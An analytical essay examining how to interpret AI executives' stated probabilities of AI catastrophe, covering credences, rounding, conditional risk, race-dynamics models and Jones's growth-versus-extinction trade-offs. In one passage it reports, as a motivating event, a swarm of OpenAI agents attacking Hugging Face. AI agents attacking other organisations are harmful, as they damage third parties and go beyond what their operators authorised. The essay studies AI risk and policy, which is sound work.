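Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, usually puts the risk from AI at 10 to 20 percent. In 2024 he said he would put it above 50 percent based only on his own reading of the arguments, but he lowered the figure to account for people who disagreed with him. He can give both numbers honestly, but only the lower one is his credence, because it reflects everything he knows, including other people's opinions.

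Beliefs also constrain one another. Suppose an executive puts a 25 percent chance on a catastrophe that would end medical research before 2035. He can't be more than 75 percent confident that by 2035 AI will have cured most cancers and research will still be going on. If he promises the cures without qualification in one interview and gives the 25 percent figure in another, he is not using that figure when he thinks about medicine.

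Looking at how an executive would act or bet on his stated percentage is the least conclusive test, because his conduct also depends on his values and nobody can collect on a bet about extinction. He could bet on a smaller event. If he claims a 25 percent chance that an AI accident will kill a thousand people by 2030, he should be glad to pay $10 for a ticket worth $100 if it happens. If he refuses, he may not believe the figure, or he may find the bet distasteful.

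These standards are demanding, and a person can fail several of them and still be afraid. Ordinary beliefs about the weather or a friend's marriage don't obey the laws of probability exactly either. If someone fails, an observer can't treat the stated percentage as precise, but it may still reflect a belief.

### Round numbers and gut feelings

Surveys that ask for the percent chance of an event tend to get suspiciously many answers of exactly 50. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued in *Fifty–Fifty = 50%?* (1999) that many of these respondents use "fifty-fifty" to mean they have no idea. A researcher who records such an answer as a credence of 0.5 mistakes ignorance for a belief. The campaign group PauseAI lists Hinton as having said "Kinda 50-50" about good outcomes for humanity, after an earlier figure of 10 percent. If he was speaking loosely, it would be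 the same mistake to read this as a fivefold increase in his fear.

Other round numbers are also vague, but more predictably so. In *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys* (2010), the economists Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari examined answers from the 2006 wave of the Health and Retirement Study, a large survey that asks older Americans for the chances of many different events. They found strong evidence of rounding, and some people rounded much more than others. They proposed using all of a person's answers to judge how coarsely that person rounds, and then treating each answer as an interval. A 40 from someone who also gives answers like 3 and 42 means roughly 40, while a 40 from someone who answers only in multiples of ten could mean anything from 35 to 45.

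Amodei has publicly given figures of 10, 20 and 25 percent. If he rounds to the nearest five, his 25 could mean anything from 22.5 to 27.5. But people who say "25 percent" in conversation often mean "one in four", and may be choosing from a short list such as 10, 25 and 50. In that case, 25 would be the nearest choice for anything from 17.5 to 37.5. Three answers are too few to show how he rounds.

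According to Axios, Hinton told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities, which includes him, is making a wild guess and "just giving you their gut feeling". A gut feeling can still be a credence, because a credence is a degree of belief and doesn't have to be calculated. His remark is a warning that what people can learn about AI from the number is limited.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

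Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should not base policy on these numbers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024), they examine what could justify such an estimate. Insurers estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes involving similar drivers, but there are no past cases like extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the danger from large asteroids using physics and the record of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and how people will govern it. That leaves personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

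Their main example is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade each other. Superforecasters are people trained in forecasting methods that work well for questions such as wars and elections. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. Few people changed their minds, even though participants could earn money for persuading others.

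They argue that track records can't settle who is right. They imagine a forecaster who is perfect except that she never goes below 1 percent, even for one-in-a-million events. With a common scoring rule, it would take roughly a hundred million forecasts to show that she was worse than a forecaster without this flaw. This argument applies less to the executives' figures, which are far above 1 percent. If someone kept saying 20 percent about things that happen 1 percent of the time, a few dozen cases would expose the error. But an executive's 20 percent can't be checked this way, because there are no comparable cases to count.

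Forecasters reply that words are worse than numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommend policies that would help "even if the risk is negligible", and a reader can't tell whether negligible means one in a thousand or one in a billion. Forecasters also point to one-off events for which numerical forecasts did well. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the crowd's probability that Russia would invade Ukraine stood at 34 percent in mid-December 2021 and jumped to 70 percent on 11 February 2022, two days after Al Jazeera published an article saying that Russia would not invade. The invasion began on 24 February. This is a fair example of forecasters beating commentators, but they could take into account Russia's earlier invasion of Ukraine, and they have no earlier case of an AI wiping out a species.

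Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments restricting people's freedom based on probabilities that nobody can justify to the people affected. They say they don't object in principle to assigning probabilities to unique events. A harsher reply, in Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), misses this argument by accusing Kapoor of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian epistemology, the theory that treats probabilities as degrees of belief.

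Someone who wants to know what an executive believes can accept most of their argument. A number with no justification may still be an accurate report of the speaker's state of mind, just as a patient can accurately report a pain that no doctor can explain. But they also suspect that some people in the AI safety community state a high p(doom) to show that they belong there and take the cause seriously. A number chosen for that reason may not reflect what the speaker believes.

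### What else a percentage can express

Some people have no single figure to report. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic, gave his p(doom) in 2023 as 10 to 90 percent. Philosophers call this an *imprecise credence* and represent it by the range of probabilities the person is not prepared to rule out. If a ticket paid a dollar in the event of doom, and he could collect, Leike would buy it for 10 cents or less, sell it for 90 cents or more, and have no settled view about prices in between.

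An executive with an imprecise credence may be able to either build or abstain without going against his beliefs. If he considers catastrophe five times as bad as success is good, the break-even probability of catastrophe is one in six, or about 17 percent. A credence of 5 to 40 percent extends to both sides of that point, so comparing the two doesn't settle whether he should build. He has to decide on some other basis, which could easily be his salary.

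The philosopher Adam Elga objected in 2010 that imprecise credences permit foolish choices. For example, one bet might lose $10 if an event happens and win $15 if it doesn't, while another wins $15 if it happens and loses $10 if it doesn't. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. Yet a person whose credence in the event ranges from 10 to 90 percent may turn down each bet when it comes, since each looks bad at one end of the range. This is a good reason to want a precise credence, but people may still lack one.

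A single figure can also hide a wide spread of opinion within one person. Suppose an executive finds three theories of how AI will develop equally plausible, and they put the risk at 0.1, 1 and 28.9 percent. His average is 10 percent, although two of the three theories say 1 percent or less. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, calculates an average risk of about 1.6 percent from out-of-control AI and argues that such averages mislead when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. The average is still the right number to use when deciding whether to build or abstain. The spread matters for what the executive should do next, because he has much to gain from finding out which theory is true. Axios writes that 10 percent inside a lab can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, and this kind of spread may be part of what its reporters heard.

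In other cases the number mostly conveys an attitude. At the 2023 conference Amodei was asked to choose between optimism and pessimism, and he said that things would probably go really well but that there was a risk, "maybe 10% or 20%". The figure conveys that the danger is serious but not likely, and 15 or 30 percent would have conveyed the same thing. Listeners may miss the intended attitude. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 percent, which Narayanan and Kapoor say left experts bewildered. They would want a figure about a thousand times lower before using that term.

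A percentage may also be a working assumption, as when an engineer designs a bridge to withstand a once-in-a-century flood without predicting one during her career. Amodei went on to say that it was "incumbent on us" to make sure AI did not go wrong, which would fit a figure chosen to keep his company careful. If so, his real credence might be lower. He has never said that he uses the number this way, though, and an observer who adopts this reading should look for company plans that depend on the number.

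### Amodei and Hassabis

Amodei's figures do moderately well on the tests. He has never attached a date to them, and has tied only one of the three to even a rough event. But they stayed between 10 and 25 percent across three wordings and two years. He has also expressed the fear without being asked for a number: Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes a 38-page essay from January 2026 in which he warned of a "real danger" of civilization-level damage unless people intervene quickly and wisely. That warning is hard to reconcile with the badge explanation, as is his dislike of the term p(doom). In 2026 he also rejected single figures for the risk altogether.

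If Amodei means what he says, his statements are consistent with his putting the probability of a civilization-scale disaster anywhere from 10 percent, the lowest figure he has given, to nearly 40 percent, the most that a loose "one in four" would cover. For extinction, the range runs from a fraction of 1 percent to nearly 40 percent.

Hassabis has given no number to test. On *Hard Fork* he argued that nobody knows because Hinton and LeCun disagree, and he repeated both "non-zero" and "nonsense" in an interview summarized in TeamDay's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen*. Royle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out* that his company's chief AI officer called the odds of AI wiping out humanity "not zero" in August 2026. The similar wording could reflect a shared opinion or a prepared company line.

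Taken literally, Hassabis's "non-zero" rules out only zero. His signature on the extinction statement narrows the range a little, because few people would rank a one-in-a-billion risk with nuclear war. How much it narrows the range depends on his values, since someone who thinks extinction is incomparably worse than any other disaster might make it a priority even at very low odds. His insistence that no one knows the risk is also hard to reconcile with near certainty of doom. His statements are therefore consistent with a probability well under 1 percent or above 50 percent. The public record doesn't show that Amodei is more afraid than Hassabis, because Hassabis's refusal to give a number doesn't mean his estimate is low.

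## Asking what the risk would be if the executive acted differently

An executive who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25 percent is forecasting an outcome that depends on many things besides his own conduct. To decide whether to keep building, he has to compare two probabilities of catastrophe, one if his firm continues and one if it stops. These are *action-conditional probabilities*, the chances of an outcome if a particular person or group takes a particular action. The 25 percent is an *unconditional probability*, averaged over everything people might do. The break-even rule obscured this difference because it assumed that abstaining was safe.

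### Two executives at 25 percent

Suppose the heads of two AI firms both put the risk at 25 percent. Each is sure his firm will stay in the race, so 25 percent is also his estimate of the risk if it does. The first thinks the risk would be 27 percent without his firm, because a more reckless competitor would take its customers. The second thinks it would be 22 percent without his, because his firm is making everyone else hurry. If they care only about the risk, the first has a reason to stay and the second has a reason to leave.

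Each executive cares about his *counterfactual impact*, the difference his choice makes compared with what would happen if he chose otherwise. If the first executive's figures were 60 and 62 percent, his reason for staying would be just as strong.

The second executive might still stay for other reasons. Reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth 0.01 × (G + L) to him, where G is the value he puts on success and L is how bad he considers a catastrophe. If he would value success equally whoever achieved it, he would need to value what he gets from taking part, such as wealth or credit, at more than 0.03 × (G + L). If L is five times G, that is 0.18 × G, or almost a fifth of the value he puts on success. If both executives give the same risk estimate and both keep building, an observer can't tell which of them is building because of his fear and which is building despite it.

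### Careful and careless paths

An unconditional figure can also conceal how much depends on people's choices. Suppose an executive thinks the risk is 5 percent if the industry and governments take a careful path and 85 percent if they take a careless one, and he gives the careful path a probability of 0.75:

0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × 85% = 3.75% + 21.25% = 25%

Someone else might put the risk at 24 percent on the careful path and 28 percent on the careless one. With the same weights, his total is also 25 percent, but he thinks care makes little difference.

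The 5 and 85 percent are conditional on what a large group does, and no executive controls the group. His own firm matters to the extent that it changes the odds of each path. Suppose the two executives at 25 percent agree completely about how dangerous the two paths are. The first would then believe that his departure would lower the chance of the careful path from 75 to 72.5 percent, raising the risk to 27 percent. The second would believe that his departure would raise that chance to about 79 percent, lowering the risk to 22 percent. They would be disagreeing about politics and competition, and an expert on the technology might have nothing to contribute.

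### What an action causes and what it indicates

A market trader packs up early when her barometer falls, so rain is more likely on days when she packs up early. Her packing up is evidence of rain but doesn't cause it. Questions about AI risk can also go wrong by confusing what an action indicates with what it causes.

Suppose an executive thinks there is a 70 percent chance that AI is easy to make safe, in which case the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent, and a 30 percent chance that it is hard, in which case the risk is 60 percent. His overall estimate is then 25 percent. He thinks that closing his firm would cut the risk by five percentage points in either case. But he would close it only if he discovered that safety was hard, much as Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. If an interviewer asks how likely a catastrophe is given that the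 firm closes, he can correctly answer 55 percent, because the closure would mean he had discovered that safety was hard. If a court closed the firm tomorrow for unrelated reasons, the risk would be 20 percent (0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 55). Closing the firm would therefore lower the risk from 25 to 20 percent, but an interviewer who compared 25 with 55 would wrongly conclude that closing it is dangerous.

A similar problem arises when firms act alike. On 12 September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting independent evaluators with employee-like access to its systems, and Sam Altman announced the same day that OpenAI would do likewise. OpenAI may have been following Anthropic's example. But Altman added, in the post that NDTV reproduces, that pacing AI development had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI for weeks, so both firms may have been responding to the same events, such as when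 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the software company Hugging Face that July.

Philosophers disagree about which rivals an executive should count as stopping if he does. Causal decision theorists would have him count only those his example would persuade. Evidential decision theorists would also let him count those who would stop at the same time because they reason as he does. An executive who takes the evidential view has more reason to stop than one who takes the causal view, even if both have the same beliefs about AI.

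### Amodei on paths and dice

Amodei himself now prefers conditional statements. In a CNN interview on the day of his commitment, Anderson Cooper asked whether he believed AI could kill all humans and what percent chance he gave it, according to The Tribune's *Chance that things go wrong*. Amodei gave no percentage. He said he used to talk in "unconditional probabilities" because they were easy to express, and that there was some chance of things going wrong but "it's not all that high." He objected that saying 10 percent "sounds like it's a roll of the dice." He was using that number as an example of how not to talk about the risk, so it doesn't count as one of his estimates.

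He preferred to describe the risk as dependent on the path taken, with a very low chance of something going wrong on the right paths and a chance that could be higher than 10 percent on the wrong ones. He thinks going too fast and going too slow are both dangerous. If "we go too slow," he told Cooper, the wrong people will be in charge of the technology, and the probability of things going wrong will again be very high.

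In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) writes that not building AI deprives humanity of its benefits or hands the technology to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast is reckless. He thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how powerful systems fail, but that an extra year or two spent on alignment now could greatly reduce the risk. He adds that a country gives up relatively little strategic advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast," a passage quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

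In the November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls that when he entered the field, people imagined AI as a set of cosmic dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He rejected the image because the size of the risk depends on what builders and governments do. Most important for judging his conduct, he also claims that a company run on Anthropic's principles could reduce the overall risk from AI compared with a world without it. That claim puts him with the executive who says 27 percent, although Amodei doesn't say how large the reduction is.

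A single figure leaves out what an executive can change, as Amodei says, but giving one doesn't imply that the odds are fixed. A driver can estimate her chance of an accident this year at 2 percent even though it depends partly on how she drives. Without the single figure, listeners don't know which path the speaker expects. If the risk is 2 percent on the right path and 80 percent on the wrong one, someone who is 90 percent confident of the right path faces a total risk of about 10 percent, while someone who is 20 percent confident faces about 64 percent. Both could give Amodei's answer about the fork word for word. Only his remark that the risk is "not all that high" suggests that he is closer to the first.

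Amodei's answer also shifted to a different outcome. Cooper had asked about the death of all humans, but the danger Amodei sees in going too slowly is that the wrong people will control AI, which could be terrible without killing anyone. To compare the risks of speed and delay, an executive has to say how bad he thinks each outcome would be, as well as how likely.

### Objections to Amodei's account

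The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI risk, replied to the second essay in December 2026. His main complaint is that Amodei asserts without argument that good choices would make the risk very small. Amodei does give a reason to think more time would help, which is that today's models are worth studying. That reason supports a lower risk on the slower path, but it doesn't show that the risk would be very small.

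Mowshowitz also asks Amodei to say whether he would favor an indefinite pause in AI development if all the relevant parties joined it. Amodei calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable" and gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. The first reason counts against a pause that leaves China out, but the other two would count even against a pause that included everyone. If Amodei said he would favor the universal pause, his case for building would depend on what his rivals would do. If he said he would not, he would be accepting some risk for the benefits even without rivals.

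People often confuse a pause by America alone with a pause by both America and China. Scott Alexander satirizes this in Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a dialogue in which one speaker keeps proposing an enforceable agreement with China and the other keeps answering that America can't pause alone. The risk if only America pauses differs from the risk if both countries pause, and an argument about one may not apply to the other.

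Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks the stakes of over-regulating AI are minuscule compared with those of under-regulating it, and that a society that stopped would probably start again before very long if the technology was as good as people hope. These are strong points against the fear of losing the benefits forever, but they don't address Amodei's other worry, that an authoritarian state would use the pause to get ahead.

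Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company is winning the race he proposes to pace. Both halves of Amodei's view suit a company in that position, since an orderly slowdown could preserve its lead and a halt would threaten its business. His stating them is therefore weak evidence for them, though the company's interest doesn't make either half false.

### "Others would build it anyway"

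An executive can keep building AI with a clear conscience, no matter how much they fear it, if their firm's departure would not change the risk. The effect of leaving depends on who would take the firm's place, how its presence affects the speed of its rivals, and how much influence it gains from being in the lead.

WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei, while announcing the delay, said that the gap between American AI companies seldom exceeds a few months and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve. If so, the frontier would usually be set back by a few months at most if the leading firm quit, and barely at all if the third-place firm did. If every American lab stopped, Chinese firms would usually catch up within six to twelve months, though they might take longer if they advance partly by following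 American ones. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei does, partly because he doubts that China would push the frontier much further alone.

A few extra months may still be worth having. If two extra years would cut the risk by ten percentage points and the benefit were proportional, three months would cut it by 1.25 points. That is small, but comparable to the two or three points that separated each executive from the other's decision.

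The claim also assumes that nobody will stop the others. In testimony to Canadian parliamentarians (openparliament.ca), the AI researcher David Krueger said he thinks the executives are desperate for something to defuse the race and wrongly believe that nothing can. He wants governments to control access to the huge stocks of computer chips needed to train frontier models. If he is right, whether others would build it anyway depends on government policy, which executives can influence by lobbying.

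Belief in this pressure is widespread. In an open letter of July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that every company and country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The letter, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, asks the US government to help develop tools for pacing AI development across the whole frontier. The signatories are well placed to feel the pressure, but they hear much the same things from their employers and can't observe what would happen if one company withdrew.

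A firm's presence can make its rivals go faster. Amodei concedes this in his second essay, writing that being ahead "accelerates the field." Mowshowitz adds that by racing toward superintelligence Anthropic induces others to do the same. The commentator Liron Shapira thinks Anthropic's work also changes what people find acceptable, because if the company that worries most about AI is building it, anyone may. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) describes a debate in which Rob Miles said that Anthropic was well placed to work on safety, but that it would be better if no company were progressing toward superintelligence. Miles's view is coherent, since a firm can improve a race that shouldn't be taking place.

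Amodei weighs the acceleration against what he calls a "Race to the Top," in which a responsible company's practices spread to its competitors. He says he asked new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them, and that those companies almost always took more interest in the practice afterward. Outsiders can't check this, and Mowshowitz worries that candidates may praise a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic. OpenAI's promise to match the evaluator commitment is better evidence because it was public. But Mowshowitz reports that the labs have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, so the practice that spread may have been weaker than the one Amodei announced.

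Amodei says the Race to the Top works best for the leading company but still works somewhat for others. Mowshowitz takes this as a reason to compete from second place. Whether that would be safer depends on how much influence a firm would lose by dropping back and how much its rivals would then relax, and neither man gives an estimate.

The two executives who put the risk at 25 percent could add up the three effects and reach different totals. The first might think his departure would add four percentage points because a worse firm would take over, add one because his influence would be gone, and remove three because his rivals would slow down, for a total of 27 percent. The second might add one point for a worse firm taking over and one for lost influence, then subtract five for slower rivals, for a total of 22 percent.

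Executives also have options besides carrying on and stopping for good. Scott Alexander has argued against what he calls "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" (SURA), on the grounds that it has no plan for what happens if the race continues. Mowshowitz's *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* summarizes Alexander's reasoning that a global pause would be best but probably won't happen, and that without one, survival may depend on having people inside the companies who take alignment seriously. Mowshowitz replies that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue.

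Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, thinks Alexander attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. A company could stop its capability research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume training if nobody followed. Suppose the risk is 25 percent now, would be 10 percent if the others joined, and would be 26 percent if they didn't and the company resumed from further behind. Pausing would then lower the expected risk if the chance of the others joining were above 1 in 16, or about 6 percent. Irving warns that such a pause isn't necessarily easier to get than a plain one, because the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' intentions. But an executive who says that quitting would be useless hasn't yet explained why he doesn't try this kind of pause.

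### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition can produce danger that no competitor wants. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

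Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The paper looks for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

The simplest case is one in which nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own. All the teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins 1/*n* of the time. If one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing. In the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, it now faces an extra chance ε of disaster. The gain and the cost balance when

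*s* × *e* / μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ / (*e* × *n*)

The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*, or zero if μ is at least *e* × *n*. It rises with the number of teams and with their enmity, and it falls as skill becomes more important than cutting corners. The paper's formulas give these results when μ is 1.5:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
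|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's skill. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to compensate, and a leader that can see a close competitor drops precautions to stay ahead. Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous too, but it makes the race safer when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a lot, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took risks.

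In the model, one competitor's restraint may also achieve little. With five teams, full enmity and no information, each team chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If all five chose complete safety, the chance would be zero. If only one did, that team would win less than 1 percent of the time, and the chance of disaster would fall to about 69.4 percent. The head of that team could honestly say that the danger is enormous and that it would disappear if every team took complete care, but that his own care would hardly help.

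But if he left the race, the other four would compete less fiercely and the risk would fall to 62.5 percent. If a new team took his place, the risk would return to 70 percent. In this model, the argument for staying depends on whether he would be replaced, and even if he were, leaving would not raise the risk. The model can't represent a firm whose presence makes the others safer, because all its teams have the same values and influence one another only by competing. Its percentages illustrate a mechanism and are not estimates for real firms.

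Later models reach some different conclusions. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance under a common risk of disaster. The firms can keep racing forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden capabilities make it harder to sustain a slower pace, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found ignorance helpful. The results may not conflict, since firms trying to keep to a slower pace need to notice when a rival cheats, while firms in a single race have no agreement to protect.

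Laboratory evidence suggests that competitors don't need unusual values to behave dangerously. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) paired participants who repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the game would last. The data didn't support the prediction that participants would behave differently at higher and lower risk levels, or that their measured attitudes to risk played a role. Unsafe choices came from early momentum, the opponent's behavior and fear of falling behind. Players in an idealized game have far less at stake than the head of an AI firm. But if people's choices in a race respond this weakly to the size of the risk, those choices are poor evidence of how large they think the risk is.

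### When every firm calls itself the safer builder

If five firms each claim to be the safest with respect to the same risk, at least four are wrong, though all five may be sincere. Two firms can both be right that they are safer than the other only if they mean different things by "safer", for example if one guards better against misuse and the other against loss of control. If one firm says its presence lowers a risk and a rival says the same risk would be lower without that firm, they can't both be right.

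Other claims are easy to reconcile. All the firms could be safer than their replacements, if those would be careless newcomers. A firm can also be safer than its rivals without being safe. According to Amodei, Coxon called Anthropic the most responsible player when he resigned. Coxon's claim could be true even if, as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI believes, no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer (quoted in Sloan 2026, *Pacing consensus*).

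Two rivals can even both be right that their own presence lowers the risk, and still be making the world more dangerous together. Suppose the risk of catastrophe looks like this:

| | Firm B builds | Firm B stops |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A builds** | 25% | 27% |
| **Firm A stops** | 27% | 15% |

While B builds, A lowers the risk by two points by staying in the field, because each firm's presence makes the other behave more responsibly. The same is true of B. But if both stopped, the risk would fall by ten points. Each executive can truthfully defend his decision by pointing to the other, but neither defense is a reason to oppose an agreement that would bind them both.

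Differences in belief can also reflect real differences in risk. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race between two players and includes a case, the "Saviour Trap," in which they hold different beliefs about the danger. The paper suggests an extension in which the players invest different amounts in safety research, so that the risk actually depends on who wins. Outsiders can partly examine a firm's claim that such investment makes it safer.

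### What an executive would have to state

"The risk would be higher without us" is hard to test as it stands. An observer could make it more testable by asking the executive for the following:

1. The chance of a named catastrophe by a named date if his firm carries on as planned, and the chance if a court closed it tomorrow for reasons unrelated to safety. Amodei's claim about a world in which Anthropic never existed answers a different question, because a firm that did good by being founded could do harm by continuing.
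2. Who would take over the firm's customers, staff and chips, and by how many months its closure would delay the frontier.
3. How likely he thinks the careful path is, and which events in the next year or two would show that the world had left it.
4. Which rivals have changed their practices because of his firm, what they would have done otherwise, and which practice he expects them to adopt next.
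5. What the risk would be if every frontier developer stopped, including those in China, and whether he would want that.
6. His firm's plans for speed and safety, recorded with an outside evaluator before he claims to have changed them. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* complains that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original date of the training run it said it was delaying.

Nobody can directly verify the risk figures, but they have to be consistent. If an executive puts the risk at 5 percent on the careful path, 85 percent on the careless one and 25 percent overall, he implies a 75 percent chance of the careful path. If he also says the risk would be 27 percent without his firm, he must believe its closure would make the careful path 2.5 percentage points less likely. An interviewer can then ask which rival or government would behave differently.

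## Working out which values make a 10–25 percent risk acceptable

An executive who believes that his firm makes catastrophe less likely has a reason to keep building, whatever else he wants. Without that belief, he needs goals that make the risk worthwhile. To find those goals, suppose that he sincerely puts the risk at 10 or 25 percent, that the catastrophe would kill everyone, and that stopping would remove the danger. These assumptions overstate the case against building, because Dario Amodei's 25 percent also covers disasters that people would survive, and his rivals would probably carry on without him.

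### Counting only his own years

Take an executive who cares only about how long he will live. Without advanced AI he expects another 40 years, which is roughly right for a healthy man in his early forties, like Amodei. If AI succeeds, better medicine gives him N extra years. If it fails, he dies at once. Building gives him (1 − p) × (40 + N) years on average and stopping gives him 40, so building is the better choice when

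p < N / (40 + N)

This is the break-even rule again, with a gain of N years and a loss of 40.

| Extra years if AI succeeds (N) | Highest acceptable risk | The same, if he discounts later years by 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11% | 6% |
| 10 | 20% | 10% |
| 20 | 33% | 16% |
| 40 | 50% | 23% |
| 1,360 | 97% | 31% |

He should accept a 10 percent risk of death in exchange for about four and a half extra years of life, and a 25 percent risk for a little over 13. Someone who expects AI to transform medicine could reasonably hope for either gain. But the extra years come at the end of his life, so if he values earlier years even slightly more than later ones, the risk he should accept falls by half.

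The sum treats every year as equally good, although years of restored health might be better than the ones he has now. It assumes that AI either kills him or delivers the medicine, when it might do neither, and that no outcome is worse than death. His only alternative is to live out his life without AI, so he can't wait for a safer version. The sum also assumes that he cares about nobody else. Counting everyone now alive equally wouldn't change the answer if the average person also had 40 years left and N to gain, because both sides of the comparison would be multiplied by eight billion.

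### Jones's model of growth and extinction

AI might make people richer as well as longer-lived. The Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how much risk of extinction greater wealth would justify. In the first of two models, Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines a society that runs a powerful AI for T years. In each of those years, consumption per person grows at a rate g and the AI has a chance δ of killing everyone. To keep things simple, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and any survivors consume the resulting amount, c, forever. Society chooses T to make this as large as possible:

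e^(−δT) × u(c)

The first part is the chance of surviving, and u(c) is the utility of consuming c, with death counted as zero.

One more year of AI is worthwhile as long as δ × v(c) is less than g, where δ is the annual risk, g is the growth rate with AI, and v(c) is the value of a year of life as a multiple of a year's consumption. Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at around $250,000 and a year's consumption at about $40,000, so v(c) is about 6. This multiple rises as people get richer, because an extra dollar means less to them and they have more to lose by dying. If the AI produces 10 percent growth at a 1 percent annual risk, society should stop using it when v(c) reaches 10.

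How soon that happens depends on the *curvature* of utility, written γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. When γ is 2 or more, extra consumption loses its value so fast that utility approaches a ceiling.

- With γ at 1, v rises from 6 to 10 only after consumption has grown by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. That takes 40 years, and the accumulated risk of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33 percent.
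- With γ at 2, v equals 7c − 1 if today's consumption is 1. It reaches 10 when consumption is up by 57 percent. Society stops after four and a half years, having accepted a 4 percent risk.
- With γ at 3, it stops after 2.4 years and a 2 percent risk.

If the annual risk is 2 percent instead of 1, society should not switch the AI on under any of these settings. Jones writes that he made up the two risk levels for illustration, but they still show that people who differ slightly about the danger, or about how much wealth matters, can reach opposite conclusions without reasoning badly.

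In the second model, AI carries a single risk at the moment of adoption. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year, which implies a life expectancy of 100. With AI, consumption either grows by 10 percent a year or becomes infinite immediately, and the death rate either stays the same or halves, which would let people live to 200 on average. Society adds up everybody's utility over time, discounting the future, and adopts AI if the risk is below 1 − U₀/U₁, where U₀ is the total without AI and U₁ the total with it. Jones gets these cutoffs:

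| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

If γ is 2 or 3, no amount of wealth justifies even a 10 percent risk, because even infinite consumption only raises utility to its ceiling. Longer lives do justify it, because lower mortality is, as Jones explains, "in the same units" as the risk of extinction, so its value doesn't shrink as people get richer. An executive who expected AI to double life expectancy could accept Amodei's 25 percent at any of the three values of γ. If he expected only prosperity, he would need a γ close to 1.

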